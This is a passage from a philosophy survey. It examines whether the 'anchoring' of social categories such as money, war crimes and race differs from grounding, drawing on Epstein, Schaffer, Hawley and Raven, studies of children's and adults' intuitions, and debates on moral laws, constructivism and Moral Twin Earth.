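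This defence is reasonable for money but easy to overuse, since anyone could protect Universality from a counterexample by moving the troublesome practice into the condition. It needs separate support, such as evidence that individual items gain and lose the status while the condition stays the same, as cowries do. The simplified theory of dollars lacks this support. Its only condition is that the Bureau issued the bill, so if that theory is right, Billy will still be a dollar when we are gone.

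### What children and adults say

Psychologists have long asked children whether an act such as hitting would still be wrong without a rule against it, and more recently they have asked similar questions about money and jobs. In a 2018 study by Alexander Noyes, Frank Keil and Yarrow Dunham, young children thought that an unfamiliar currency could still buy things whatever the community intended. Children did not reliably distinguish money from tools until they were about eight or nine. Noyes told the Yale Daily News that dollar bills, unlike hammers, would stop working if Americans stopped using them.

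In *Institutional Actors*, the same researchers, Noyes, Keil and Dunham, turned to social roles. They told 120 children aged four to eleven about Vawnsie Island, where people called Cauters decide how to punish rule-breakers. One day the islanders decide that a different set of people are the Cauters. The researchers asked whether one of the old Cauters can still make up a punishment. For roles like this, four- and five-year-olds said no in 26% of trials, and eight- and nine-year-olds in 82%. The researchers also asked about healing, building and farming, which take skill but do not need recognition. For these, the eight- and nine-year-olds said no about half the time, perhaps because "can" sometimes means "is allowed to".

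In a second study, the researchers asked 90 children whether the action would still have its usual result. For example, they asked whether two islanders would still count as best friends if a former officiant gave a long speech at their best-friend ceremony, and whether people would still laugh if a former joke-teller told a really funny joke. Eight- and nine-year-olds said that the action would fail in 77% of the cases that needed recognition and 8% of the others. Four- and five-year-olds hardly distinguished the two kinds of case, at 32% and 28%.

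So by middle childhood, these children thought that some powers depend on other people's recognition. But the islanders replaced the Cauters without changing what it takes to be a Cauter. If a Cauter is whoever the islanders currently recognise as one, the story removed a ground but did not change the anchors.

In *Subjectivity and Social Constitution*, Noyes, Dunham and Keil tested whether category membership changes when the surrounding society does. In their studies, 270 children and 360 adults considered people and objects from the United States that wash up in a foreign society and take on different roles there. Adults and older children were more likely to say that membership had changed for institutional categories, such as police officers, than for artefacts, such as hammers. The youngest children did not think that any of the categories depended on society in this way.

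The researchers also asked participants whether a community that sorted things differently from Americans might be right. In three of the four studies, participants were less willing to accept this possibility for institutional categories than for artefacts. Apparently, people can believe that a category depends on social practices and also that a whole community can be wrong about what belongs to it.

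In *Money on My Mind*, Guala, Noyes and Keil (2025) report the experiment closest to Hawley's example. They told 195 adults about "post-America", where a virus has destroyed American society, the Federal Reserve no longer exists, and the survivors trade with cigarettes or shells. Participants then rated statements from 1 (totally disagree) to 6 (totally agree). They rejected the statement that a dollar bill "counts as money in post-America", giving it an average rating of 1.57. But they were divided on "This is money", which 37% rated 6 and 28% rated 1.

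These statements resemble the two readings above. Participants judging "Counts as money in post-America" have to go by post-America's practices, while those judging "This is money" can choose which practices to apply. Guala and colleagues instead think the split arises because some people classify a bill by what its makers intended it to be. In a second study, 206 people read about an invented island currency and their answers split in much the same way, so familiarity with dollars doesn't explain the split. Across the two studies, about 40% of participants went only by an object's current status, 25% only by its original purpose, and 30% by both. Having studied economics made no detectable difference in the second study.

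In a third study, 198 people rated eight objects that differed in whether people recognised them as money, traded with them, or had originally made them to be money. Recognition raised the ratings by about two points, while use and original purpose each raised them by a little over one. Recognition alone brought an object just above the midpoint of the scale, but use alone did not.

These results support Hawley insofar as most participants tied money to its current place in society. They do not refute Universality, because the Post-America case, like that of Khan and the Geneva Conventions, compares different times, and no participant judged a world in which money had never existed. The answers also fit the view that current recognition is one of money's grounds.

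It is unclear how much we can learn from such answers about social facts themselves. If social categories exist because of how people classify things, then people's judgements help make it true that something is money, and a survey is good evidence. But Guala and colleagues note that money might instead work through patterns of behaviour that people do not understand, in which case their ideas about it could be wrong. The value of a survey probably varies with the category. Everyday classification may well help anchor the everyday category of money, but treaties and verdicts determine whether obedience excuses a soldier, so a poll could not settle it. Empirical work on the psychology of these categories is also sparse, according to Dunham's (2026) *The emergence of “institutional” cognition*.

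### When practices set conflicting conditions

The test assumes that our practices have set a definite condition that we can apply to another world. Brouwer argues that our practices may set conflicting conditions, because different people set them at different times and nobody checks them as a whole.

The logician Graham Priest imagines a state with one law that gives the vote to anyone who owns a certain amount of property and another that denies it to women. The legislators never consider that a woman might own that much, but eventually one does. She has the right to vote under the first law but not under the second. On Brouwer's view, the legal facts about her are contradictory, although nothing about the woman or her property is.

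An ancient story has the same structure. Protagoras taught Euathlus rhetoric for a fee due when Euathlus won his first case. Euathlus put off practising, so Protagoras sued him for the money. If Euathlus wins, the contract requires him to pay, but the verdict releases him from paying. In a modern example, the philosopher Ted Cohen argued that the official rules of baseball once made a runner both safe and out if he reached first base at the same moment as the tag. The 2010 edition fixed the rule.

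Such cases are probably rare. People usually set conditions for having a status and treat everybody else as lacking it, so nobody can both have and lack it. Many legal systems also have a rule that later laws override earlier ones, and Brouwer has to stipulate that Priest's imaginary state has no such rule. The baseball example is also doubtful, because an umpire has to call the runner safe or out. If umpires' calls help anchor the conditions in baseball, as verdicts do for war crimes, we can't tell from the rulebook alone that any runner was both.

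For those who want to rule out contradictions, Brouwer recommends *anchor holism*. On this view, practices together select whichever consistent set of conditions fits them best, rather than setting conditions one at a time. In Brouwer's imaginary village, an official called the Reeve declares that sheep are not for eating and later that mutton is to be served on Fridays. The villagers ignore the second declaration, so an anthropologist has good reason to leave it out of an account of the village. But the Reeve also declares that lambs born on a Sunday are noble, and that lambs born at a weekend are not. The villagers agree with both declarations, and nothing practical depends on either. Dropping one would make the anthropologist's account fit what the villagers say less well.

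A classical logician has a reason to drop one of the declarations anyway, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, including many that the villagers would reject. Brouwer thinks this reason won't persuade anybody who hasn't already ruled out contradictions. If somebody accepts both declarations, the conflict also arises in other worlds under the test for Universality. A lamb born on a Sunday in a valley that nobody ever settled would be both noble and not noble by the villagers' conditions.

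## Deciding whether anchoring is a relation of its own

If Universality is true, Khan is a war criminal even in a world that ends in 1300. Epstein concludes from this that anchoring and grounding are different relations. Schaffer (2019), in *Anchoring as Grounding*, accepts Universality but rejects the conclusion. According to Epstein and Raven, Schaffer holds that anchoring is a kind of grounding, so a full list of what makes Mladić a war criminal has to include the treaties and verdicts as well as the killings. Epstein calls this position conjunctivism.

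Epstein's 2025 book illustrates the difference with a simple definition of ownership, on which a person owns a plot of land if and only if they were the first to occupy it. A conjunctivist also requires that everyone in the person's society has agreed to this rule. The agreement looks like a condition of owning because nobody would own anything without it. But then the definition of every social category would need a similar addition, and many definitions in the field would be incomplete, such as one that defines group belief by a group's official position alone. Epstein thinks that theorists commonly assume conjunctivism and then write definitions that leave the anchors out, which appears inconsistent.

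### The modal argument

Modal facts are facts about what could have been or what must be. That Mladić gave the order is a non-modal fact, while that he could have refused is a modal one. In the reply to Schaffer, Epstein builds the case for two relations from four premises:

- *Explanation.* Facts about treaties, verdicts and the practice of states help to explain, without causing it, why Mladić is a war criminal.
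- *Universality.* There is a world where Mladić is a war criminal but where neither those facts nor any substitutes hold.
- *Non-modality.* The fact that Mladić is a war criminal is a non-modal fact.
- *Sufficiency.* If a non-modal fact has grounds at all, some collection of non-modal facts fully grounds it.

Call the world in Universality *w*. By Non-modality and Sufficiency, some non-modal facts fully ground Mladić's being a war criminal in *w*. Philosophers usually take grounding to be *factive*, meaning that one fact can ground another in a world only if both hold there. The treaties do not hold in *w*, so they cannot be among the grounds there, although the order and the killings can. But by Explanation, the treaties help to explain why somebody who did those things is a war criminal. They therefore explain without grounding, which Epstein calls anchoring.

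The treaties plausibly help explain why the actual Mladić is a war criminal, since his world contains them, but the argument also needs them to help explain why he is one in *w*, where there are no treaties. Epstein thinks that our treaties explain something about *w* too, because they gave the category the condition that Mladić meets there. An opponent could insist that treaties explain facts only in worlds that have them, but then the same killings would, oddly, be enough to make Mladić a war criminal in *w* and only part of what is enough here.

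The argument depends on differences between possible worlds, not between times or places. As we saw with Khan, the Conventions could still be among the grounds of a much earlier fact in the same world.

Schaffer restates the argument by saying that anchoring "exports" across worlds and grounding does not. Epstein finds the word misleading, because grounds often cover much more than the facts they ground. For example, on a familiar view, the law that any two bodies attract each other grounds the fact that the earth and the sun do, although the law also covers every other pair of bodies. Emilie Pagano also discusses exportation in *Social Construction, Social Kinds, and Exportation* (2023). Epstein lists Pagano, Guala, Haslanger, Hawley and Schaffer among the philosophers who reject a sharp separation between anchors and grounds.

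### Is there a rule hidden in "war criminal"?

A conjunctivist could deny Universality. Schaffer accepts it, so he has to reject something else, and in his *relations reply* he rejects Non-modality. On this view, "war criminal" stands for a relation between a person and a rule, even though the phrase does not mention a rule. Mladić is a war criminal because he stands in this relation to the rule that is actually in force where we are.

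Schaffer compares this with being taller than he is. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, who died in 1940, was taller than Schaffer, and so is Hagrid, the half-giant in the Harry Potter books. Part of what makes the claim about Hagrid true is Schaffer's height in the actual world, where Hagrid does not exist. Similarly, part of what makes Khan a war criminal in the world that ends in 1300 would be a rule in ours. If ordinary relations can connect one world with another, we do not need anchoring to do it.

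Epstein replies that being a lamp, an auction or a peasant does not seem to be a relation to a rule. An object may be a lamp only if its maker intended it to give light, but that is a relation to its maker, not to a set of standards. If our practices had been different, we might have had a category of "shlamps" instead, but this would be a different category, not lamps by another standard. When we look for lamps in other countries or centuries, we apply the same standard.

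How a category seems is weak evidence, though. Motion seems to be a simple property of the moving object, but physicists found that things move only relative to other things. Some social categories are obviously relative too. Driving on the left is legal in Britain and illegal in France, and asking whether it is legal makes little sense without a country in mind. If "legal" involves an unstated body of law, "war criminal" might too.

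Epstein makes a better point in doubting that any simple predicate has a comparison between worlds built into it. Suppose that Alice exists in some possible world but not in ours. "Alice is taller than Schaffer" might mean that she would be taller than Schaffer if she existed here, or if he existed there, or that her height there is greater than his height here. To specify which, we need a longer sentence that mentions the worlds. If Epstein is right, Schaffer's account makes social categories unlike any relational property we know of.

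Schaffer also has to say which rule counts. If it is always ours, adding the rule to the relation achieves very little. If it can vary, Epstein cannot see what would determine whether we use our own rule, the local one or a neighbour's. This question doesn't arise on Epstein's view, because different practices would have produced a different category.

Hawley's example of historians gives Schaffer some support. Historians can ask whether Caligula broke our laws of war or those of his own day, and readers can usually tell from the context which they mean. Epstein has to allow for the same shifts, and does so by saying that the historian has moved from one category to another. The disagreement is then about whether we have one category with a place for a rule or many categories without such a place, and how people talk does not seem to settle it.

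Some of Epstein's readers thought the relations reply fails for a simpler reason. If a rule in our world partly grounds a fact in *w*, grounding is not factive. Epstein did not press this objection, and limited Sufficiency to non-modal facts to avoid the dispute. Schaffer could perhaps answer that it is true at every world, including *w*, that the *actual* world has our rule. But then the fact that Khan is a war criminal in *w* would be partly a fact about us, which it does not seem to be.

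### Do the treaties only fix a meaning?

Schaffer's *definitions reply* rejects Explanation instead. On this view, the treaties only fix what "war criminal" means and don't help to make anybody a war criminal. Once the meaning is fixed, anyone who orders such a massacre is a war criminal by definition. Khan is one in *w* for the same reason that an unmarried man is a bachelor even in a world where nobody speaks English. David Chalmers defended this view in discussions with Epstein and Schaffer, and Kit Fine independently proposed a version of it. The idea may go back to John Locke, who thought that some kinds have a nature for us to discover, while others have only the nature we give them by associating ideas with a word.

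Article 8.2 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, defines "war crimes", which seems to support Schaffer. Epstein argues that if this definition were *stipulative*, simply laying down what the term means, it would contradict Article 21, which also directs the court to sources of law outside the Statute. A stipulative definition would also let us work out what counts as a war crime just by understanding the words. We often cannot do this, because some of the relevant customs are unknown until somebody investigates them.

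"Contradiction" may be too strong a word, since Article 8.2 defines war crimes only for the purposes of the Statute, and Article 21 gives the Statute priority over the other sources. But the limit in Article 8.2 also counts against Schaffer, because a definition that one court uses for its own purposes cannot settle who is a war criminal everywhere. Mladić's judges, for example, worked under a different statute, and states adopted the Rome Statute in 1998, three years after Srebrenica.

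Schaffer could drop the claim about stipulation and say that customs, verdicts and treaties gradually gave the term its meaning. Epstein answers that a word may get its meaning this way by coming to refer to a category that already stands out. In that case, the practices had anchored the category before the word referred to it, which brings us back to Explanation.

The definitions reply also has trouble with categories that nobody has named. Dogs, rats and most insects were taboo as food in the United States long before Epstein coined "un-American food", and before anthropologists had the idea of a cultural taboo. Epstein imagines a world that contains only human corpses, which both Jews and Americans refuse to eat. If a category had to be named before it could apply in other worlds, that world would have contained unkosher food but no un-American food until Epstein coined the term. Anthropologists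 who treat the two taboos alike would be badly wrong about one of them.

A defender of Schaffer could reply that we have the phrase now and can use it to describe any world, including worlds where nobody ever had it. But before the phrase existed, a pattern in what Americans ate and what disgusted them already separated dog from beef, so the separation did not depend on a fact about a word. Epstein's example therefore shows that some anchors are not meaning-fixing facts. The modal argument needs the pattern to help explain why a particular dog is un-American food in a world without Americans, and it is less clear that the example shows this.

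Schaffer has also come to doubt the definitions reply because of a point from the philosopher Asya Passinsky. Schaffer counts a category as socially constructed only if its anchors are part of the metaphysical explanation of facts about its members. If the anchors only fix the meaning of a word, racial, gender and legal categories are not socially constructed, which Schaffer is reluctant to accept.

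### Anchors as grounds of the frame principle

Hawley proposes a single relation, grounding, that works in two steps. Americans' acceptance grounds the frame principle for dollars. The frame principle and the fact that Billy came from the Bureau then ground the fact that Billy is a dollar. On this account, the acceptance and Billy's origin are both grounds, but they differ in what they ground.

The two steps are separable. Epstein mainly objects to counting the frame principle among Billy's grounds, and someone could agree with him about that and still hold that the acceptance grounds the principle. "Anchoring" would then just be a name for grounding a frame principle.

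This proposal also helps answer another of Epstein's arguments, that the two relations connect different sorts of things. On his view, grounding connects facts with a further fact, while anchoring connects facts with a way in which facts of some type get their grounds. But if it is a fact that coming from the Bureau makes bills dollars, we can ask what grounds that fact, as we can with any other. It may be an unusual fact, but that alone does not make its relation to the facts behind it something other than grounding.

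*The Ant Trap* also argues that conjunctivism leads to a regress. Suppose Americans accept that a bill's coming from the Bureau fully grounds its being a dollar. If their acceptance is one of the grounds, what they accept is false, because the bill's origin is not enough. So they would have to accept that the origin and their acceptance together ground its being a dollar. But this more complicated acceptance would be a ground too, so they would have to accept something more complicated still, and so on.

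Hawley replies that people do not have to accept anything about grounding. They can accept that bills from the Bureau are dollars, and this is true because they accept it. Similarly, a community can accept that anyone who kills with premeditated malice is a first-degree murderer without having a view about what grounds what. This seems to describe correctly what people accept, and Epstein's reply to Hawley relies on the modal argument rather than the regress.

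Hawley also doubts that Epstein needs a special logic to compare changes in anchors with changes in grounds. Suppose a rabbit hops into a bush to escape a predator. It would not have done so if the predator had been elsewhere, or if the parts of its body had stayed still. The predator is a cause and the movement of the parts is a ground, yet we can assess both claims in the same way without confusing causes with grounds. The example counts against Epstein's logic, but it doesn't show that anchors are grounds, because anchors and grounds could support similar claims about what would have happened and still be different, as causes and grounds are.

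The modal argument is still a problem for Hawley's two steps. In a world with no treaties, verdicts or substitutes for them, nothing grounds the frame principle for war criminals. If the principle therefore does not hold there, Khan is not a war criminal in that world. Hawley can accept this on the reading that many historians prefer. But Hawley also allows a reading that holds our own anchors fixed, and on that reading the principle has to hold in a world that lacks its grounds.

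### Raven's attempt to do without anchoring

Raven tries to show that this is possible. He assumes for the sake of argument that our categories apply to worlds without our practices, and asks whether that forces us to accept anchoring. His argument uses four letters:

- **G:** Khan ordered the slaughter of Nishapur.
- **S:** Khan is a war criminal.
- **A:** States enacted the Geneva Conventions.
- **R:** To be a war criminal is to meet the conditions that the Conventions actually state.

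The sign ≺ means "partly grounds", □ means "necessarily", ◇ means "possibly", and □→ means "if that had been so, this would have been so". Raven calls these four propositions the etic data:

| Name | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Set Up | A sets up R | The Conventions gave the category its conditions. |
| Universality | □(R → (G → G ≺ S)) | Necessarily, if R holds and Khan gave the order, he is a war criminal partly because he gave it. |
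| Counterfactual | (¬A ∧ R ∧ G) □→ G ≺ S | If there had been no Conventions, but R had held and Khan had given the order, he would have been a war criminal partly because he gave it. |
| Possibility | ◇(¬A ∧ R ∧ G ≺ S) | There could have been no Conventions while R held and Khan was a war criminal partly because he gave the order. |

Raven's "Universality" is not Epstein's thesis of that name, which is closer to Possibility.

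Raven reads Set Up as the claim that the Conventions ground R. Both are facts about our world. In the other three propositions, the grounding claim is inside the claim about what is necessary, possible or would have been so. For example, according to Possibility, things could have been such that Khan's order partly grounded his being a war criminal. If things had been that way, the order and the status would have been in the same world. So none of the four propositions requires a fact in one world to ground a fact in another.

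Raven suspects that talk of worlds creates the problem. If we think of possible worlds as places, it seems that a rule made in one would have to be carried to the others before it could apply there. This difficulty goes away if we say only that things could have been different, because we are then no longer describing separate places.

To match Epstein's thesis, Possibility also has to rule out substitutes for the Conventions. Raven considers a version that does, in which R holds without grounds. He points out that a fact can have different grounds in different circumstances. For example, he is a philosopher or a monarch because he is a philosopher, but this could have been true because he was a monarch instead. Something grounds the fact in both cases, though. It is harder to understand how R could depend on the Conventions in our world and hold with no grounds at all in a world that never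 had them.

Raven accepts that removing an obstacle does not explain how our rules apply in such a world. For that, he uses his distinction between truth *in* a world and truth *at* it. R could be true at the world that ends in 1300, just as "Socrates does not exist" is true at a world without Socrates.

But the two cases differ. Socrates's absence from a world is enough to make "Socrates does not exist" true at that world, whereas the order and the massacre in the world that ends in 1300 make "Khan is a war criminal" true at that world only if R is already our standard. Schaffer could say that R is part of what we mean by "war criminal", or that Khan's status is a relation to our rule, while Epstein would say that the Conventions anchored R for every world. The distinction between "in" and "at" is compatible with all three answers, so it does not explain the etic data on its own.

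Raven's main argument may still succeed, because Raven claims only that the four propositions do not require anchoring. But those propositions do not include Epstein's premise Explanation as it applies to Khan's world, namely that our Conventions help explain why Khan is a war criminal *there*. Anyone who accepts that premise still needs to say what kind of explanation our Conventions provide.

Raven suggests at the end of his paper that the Conventions may explain both R and its necessity, which could help with this. He leaves open whether they would explain the necessity directly or by way of R. He compares the indirect route to Fine's view that the nature of the set whose only member is Socrates explains why Socrates must be its member. If R is necessary, it also holds in Khan's world, and Khan's order can ground his status there without relying on our world.

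The drawback is that this requires an unusual kind of necessity. States might never have enacted the Conventions, in which case perhaps nothing would have made R necessary. On the standard view, whatever is metaphysically necessary could not have failed to be so, but this would not hold for social necessity. Raven also sees a threat of contradiction, since one community's convention might make something necessary that another community's convention leaves contingent.

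It is hard to say whether Raven's theory or Epstein's is simpler overall. Raven avoids a second relation but may need a second kind of necessity, while Epstein needs a second relation and a distinction between contexts of anchoring and contexts of obtaining. Epstein concedes that one relation and one dimension of possibility would be neater, but thinks it is too early to give much weight to neatness.

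Accepting that we can apply our categories to other cultures doesn't settle whether anchoring is a relation of its own. Finocchiaro (2021), in *How to Project a Socially Constructed Sexual Orientation*, asks whether bisexuality was widespread in ancient Greece, and argues that it is coherent to apply one culture's categories to another. Finocchiaro adapts a model by Iris Einheuser in which conventions carve up an underlying reality, or substratum. Epstein, Schaffer and Raven can all agree that the question about Greece makes sense, since they disagree only about what explains why it does.

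### Whether either relation is useful

Mari Mikkola is more sceptical in *Grounding and anchoring* (2019), a commentary on *The Ant Trap*. According to Epstein's reply, Mikkola considers anchoring superfluous and objects to using grounding in social ontology at all. The objection to grounding applies beyond Epstein's book, since *Social constructs and how not to ground them* (Baysan 2024) describes a current trend of using grounding to state claims about social construction.

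Part of the disagreement between Epstein and Mikkola is about terms. Mikkola took Epstein to mean that a frame principle stays the same while the grounding conditions differ between worlds. Epstein replies that, under the same frame principle, the grounds can differ but the conditions cannot. For example, a computer screen might show a red square because of either of two pixel arrangements, and one general condition covers both.

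Epstein's answer to the larger doubt is mostly practical. He thinks metaphysicians should use the best tools they currently have if those tools distinguish things that people otherwise confuse. He came to accept anchoring only reluctantly, and counts its usefulness in later work as evidence for it. That usefulness is a good reason to ask separately what makes something a dollar and what sets the condition for being one. It is a weaker reason to believe in a second relation, because Schaffer and Hawley can ask both questions without positing one.

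Schaffer also objects that anchoring would be a peculiar relation, recognized only by social ontologists. Epstein replies that anchoring is not limited to social facts. Gold and electrons also have membership conditions, and Epstein thinks there are metaphysical reasons why they are real kinds and why they have the conditions they do. This answers the objection, but Epstein then has to explain what could anchor the conditions for being gold, which is far from obvious.

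### Using the distinction without settling the dispute

In the 2025 book, Epstein writes "I will remain agnostic" about conjunctivism, although he later mentions in passing that he rejects it. His neutrality is methodological, since he thinks that studying the anchors separately makes theories clearer even if they belong in the definition of a category. He reports that Schaffer and Jenkins agree.

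The book also discusses the philosopher Michael Root's view that race "does not travel", which helps show why the answer might vary between categories. As Ron Mallon states the principle, a person belongs to a race at a place only if people there use that racial category to divide people. If Root is right, a social practice is among the conditions for being a member of a race. But the Greeks applied their category of barbarians to outsiders, and it is not clear that the outsiders had to use the category themselves to count as barbarians. If the conditions for membership include the practices behind the category in only some cases, conjunctivism is false as a general thesis, even if it is right about those cases.

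Hawley rejects anchoring as a second relation but still finds the distinction useful for questions of justice. Jenkins uses the term "ontic injustice" for the wrong of having a social status imposed on one, which is distinct from any harm the status later causes. For example, a law that made some people serfs would wrong them even if their lord never used his powers over them. To judge such a case, we need to know who set up the status and whether the people who have it had any say. We can answer these questions without deciding whether setting up a status is a kind of grounding. Hawley, writing in Scotland just after the Brexit vote of June 2016, found such questions pressing.

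The distinction is just as useful to reformers. In the 1840s, English freehold land societies helped working men meet the existing condition for voting by buying enough property, while the Chartists campaigned to change the condition so that all men could vote. A conjunctivist can describe both strategies as well as Epstein can.

Social scientists can also keep using fixed categories in their models. Epstein's example is a model of how different incentives might have reduced war crimes in the Syrian conflict. The researcher varies what commanders stand to gain and keeps the condition for a war crime the same. Because the treaties stay in place throughout, even someone who rejects Universality can use the model. The research on groups in the second half of *The Ant Trap* does not depend on the dispute either, as Epstein noted before Hawley did.

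## Applying the distinction to moral facts

People clearly set up the categories of dollars, baseball and Italian marriage, so we only have to ask who did it and how. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, sets the conditions for an act to be wrong. Some think human practices do, some think something else does, and others think nothing has to.

Suppose that some boys throw stones at a tied-up dog because they enjoy hearing it yelp. Their boredom is one of the causes of what they do, but it is no part of what makes it wrong. The grounds are that the stones hurt the dog and that the boys throw them for the fun of hurting it. If we take out the boys and the dog, we get a moral counterpart of a frame principle:

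*For every act x, the fact that somebody did x to cause pain for fun grounds the fact that x is wrong.*

The British philosopher W.D. Ross held that acts have moral properties only because they have other properties. Berker, in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, argues that moral principles should therefore include a "because". Utilitarians, for example, claim that morality requires certain acts because they produce the most happiness, not only that the required acts are always the ones that do. Similarly, in the example of the drawer of dollar bills, a true generalization did not explain why anything was a dollar.

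### Principles without anchors

Perhaps nothing makes the principle about pain hold. Each wrong act is wrong because of something, but it does not follow that general moral principles also hold because of something. In *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, Fogal and Risberg complain that philosophers often overlook this difference. Berker suggests that nothing might explain why the way agony feels is a reason to avoid it. He does not find this obviously mysterious, though he would find it mysterious if something he did last week was wrong for no reason.

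Hawley thought that the condition for being a dollar could not be a brute fact. One reason to agree is that we can easily imagine a different condition, such as being a silver coin. It is much harder to imagine a world where tormenting the dog for fun is fine. That may suggest that nobody set up the condition for being wrong, although we will see from the case of slavery that this evidence is weaker than it seems.

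Alternatively, the principle might hold because of what wrongness is. A black ball is black or blue because it is black, and this plausibly follows from the nature of "or"; nobody had to arrange it. Similarly, it might be in the nature of wrongness that causing pain for fun makes an act wrong. The comparison is imperfect, because anyone who understands "or" can see how it works, while people who understand "wrong" equally well disagree about what makes acts wrong. But some natures take work to discover. For example, people were familiar with water long before chemists discovered its composition.

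### What moral laws explain

Other philosophers appeal to moral laws. Gideon Rosen's *What is a Moral Law?* (2017) explores the view that an act is wrong because of its non-moral features together with a general moral law. On this view, the grounds of the boys' wrongdoing include the stones, the dog and their motive, as well as the law that causing pain for fun is wrong.

Berker argues that laws cannot be grounds in this way. Suppose Ann breaks a promise, which is wrong unless something more important outweighs it. If the law is that breaking a promise *fully* makes an act wrong in this sense, then breaking the promise is already enough to make Ann's act wrong, so the law is redundant as a ground. If the law is only that all promise-breaking is wrong in every possible world, it does not explain why Ann's act is wrong. Similarly, everything red and round is red in every possible world, but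 that does not explain why a particular ball is red.

Epstein's regress argument about dollars had a similar structure. We could never finish stating a moral law that included itself among the grounds. Under such a law, breaking a promise *together with this very law* would make an act wrong, and we would have to replace each mention of the law with the whole law, which mentions itself again.

David Enoch's *How Principles Ground* (2019) responds to Berker by separating two kinds of grounding. Metaphysical grounding connects a ball's being crimson with its being red, while normative grounding connects an act's ordinary features with its moral ones. Ann's breaking her promise could then be a full normative ground of her act's wrongness but only a partial metaphysical ground, because the full metaphysical ground also includes the moral law. Enoch thinks the distinction is also useful elsewhere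 in moral philosophy. Berker considers a reply of this kind and asks why two unrelated relations should fit together so neatly. If they are related because normative grounding is just metaphysical grounding with the law left out, stating the law in full leads back to the circle.

A law could also stay outside the grounds and explain *why* Ann's breaking her promise makes her act wrong. This proposal is the closest of these to anchoring. Elliot Salinger prefers it in *Moral laws and moral worth* because of a common intuition about motives. We tend to think less of someone who visits a sick friend because it is the right thing to do than of someone who goes because the friend is lonely. Salinger argues that this difference is hard to explain if moral laws are among the grounds of rightness, presumably because the first visitor would then be responding to part of what makes the visit right.

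Berker objects that general facts do not usually make their instances hold. Being black makes every black thing black or blue, but that general truth does not make it so for a particular ball. He also rejects the idea that laws govern the connection between grounds and wrongness without being among the grounds, as a law of nature might govern how a baseball breaks a window without being one of the causes. On his view, moral principles summarise many separate explanations, including the one in Ann's case, and do not help to explain any of them.

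Fogal and Risberg reply that this leaves a pattern unexplained. Suppose that Matti is a good person because of certain ordinary features, and that Folke has exactly the same features. Then Folke must be good too, and so must anyone with those features in any possible world. But if Matti's features alone explain why Matti is good, that explanation doesn't cover why Folke or anyone else like them must be good. The pattern would be "a kind of modal miracle". Berker could appeal to a rule that Rosen (2010) calls Formality, which says that if certain features make one thing good, they make anything that has them good. Fogal and Risberg answer that this rule would itself be a coincidence if general principles never explained anything.

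They think that explaining an act's wrongness takes both the act's features and a principle, each with its own role. A law can then list every feature that makes acts wrong without listing itself, just as a law of nature can list causes without being a cause itself. To write such laws, they borrow a symbol from the philosopher Martin Glazier. Berker distrusts it because ordinary English has no equivalent. They reply with Rudolf Carnap's comparison of ordinary language to a pocket knife, which is useful for many jobs but too crude for some.

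This explains the pattern better than Berker's view does, provided that the basic principles could not have been different. But it does not explain what makes those principles hold, because a moral law is itself a frame principle, and the dispute is about what frame principles do once they hold. One law can explain another, as when a utilitarian says that tormenting dogs is wrong because it reduces happiness, but we can then ask what makes the utilitarian principle hold. Berker takes no stand on what grounds moral principles, and Fogal and Risberg leave open what explains them.

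### Three jobs for human practices

Constructivists and relativists think human attitudes or practices are involved at this point. Roughly, constructivists think moral facts depend on what people value, or would value after suitable reflection, and relativists think moral facts vary between people or societies. For example, the constructivist Sharon Street thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own evaluative judgements.

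The claim that wrongness depends on what people think is ambiguous. It could mean that practices are among the grounds of an act's wrongness, that they anchor the conditions for wrongness, or that they only fix what the word "wrong" refers to.

Practices are clearly among the grounds of some moral facts. Suppose showing someone the sole of your shoe is an insult in a certain country. If a guest does it there to humiliate a host, the local custom is part of what makes the act wrong. A realist, who thinks moral principles hold whatever people think of them, can accept this, because the principle that it is wrong to humiliate people for no reason could hold everywhere even though different gestures humiliate people in different places.

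Morton (2021), in *Normative principles and the nature of mind-dependence*, makes a similar point about utilitarianism. Happiness is a state of mind, so utilitarians think facts about minds make acts right or wrong. But a utilitarian can think the principle of maximising happiness would hold even if everyone rejected it.

The claim that disapproval partly grounds the wrongness of *every* wrong act is more controversial. Morton objects that this conflicts with everyday explanations, such as that a man's affair was wrong because it hurt his wife so deeply. If society's disapproval is also necessary, the hurt alone is not enough to make the affair wrong. A relativist could reply that the everyday explanation is incomplete, as most explanations are. Morton thinks at least some everyday explanations are complete.

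If practices are anchors instead, there is no conflict. The hurt fully grounds the wrongness of the affair, and our practices are the reason that hurting someone in this way is enough to make an act wrong. Morton's proposal has the same structure, though he does not use the word "anchoring". He argues that a moral fact depends on minds if the principle connecting it to its grounds holds because of facts about minds.

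In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. On Morton's reading of the second option, the gods' love makes obeying one's parents pious. A son's act is pious because he obeyed his father, and the gods need not have any attitude to that particular act. Morton reads Hamlet's "thinking makes it so" in the same way. On this reading, a Dr Pepper is good because it is sweet, but sweetness makes drinks good only because of what somebody thinks.

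Practices have the smallest role if they only settle what the word "wrong" refers to, as the treaties do for "war criminal" in Schaffer's definitions reply. If English speakers had used "wrong" to mean "illegal", the sentence "tormenting a dog is wrong" would have meant something different, but the boys' behaviour would have been no better.

### Moral Twin Earth

The philosopher Richard Boyd explained in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) how our practices could fix what moral words refer to without affecting what is wrong. People referred to H2O as "water" long before they knew any chemistry, because H2O was what they drank and washed in, and their dealings with it shaped what they said about water. Boyd thought moral words work in much the same way. Roughly, "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of the word, so that what we say about goodness tends to describe that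 property more accurately over time. We can then investigate the property and find that we were mistaken about it.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons challenged this account in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. It adapts Hilary Putnam's earlier one about a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks like water but is chemically different. When people there say "water", they refer to their own liquid, so they don't contradict us if they say that water is not H2O.

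On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" to guide their behaviour and to praise and blame each other, just as we do. But suppose a property to do with consequences regulates our use of these words, while a property to do with duties regulates theirs. We say it is right to break a promise to save five strangers some trouble, and they say it is wrong. If Boyd is correct, the two groups are referring to different properties and do not disagree. Yet they seem to disagree, and each group seems to think the other has made a moral mistake.

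The objection seems to apply to anchoring too. Epstein holds that different practices would have set up a different category, as with lamps and "shlamps". If the practices of two societies anchor different conditions for what each calls "wrong", each society has its own category and can be right about it. A defender of anchoring could reply that the two societies still disagree about how to act, or about which category people should use when they blame each other. That would explain some of the conflict, but the defender would have to give up the natural thought that the societies disagree about the same thing, wrongness.

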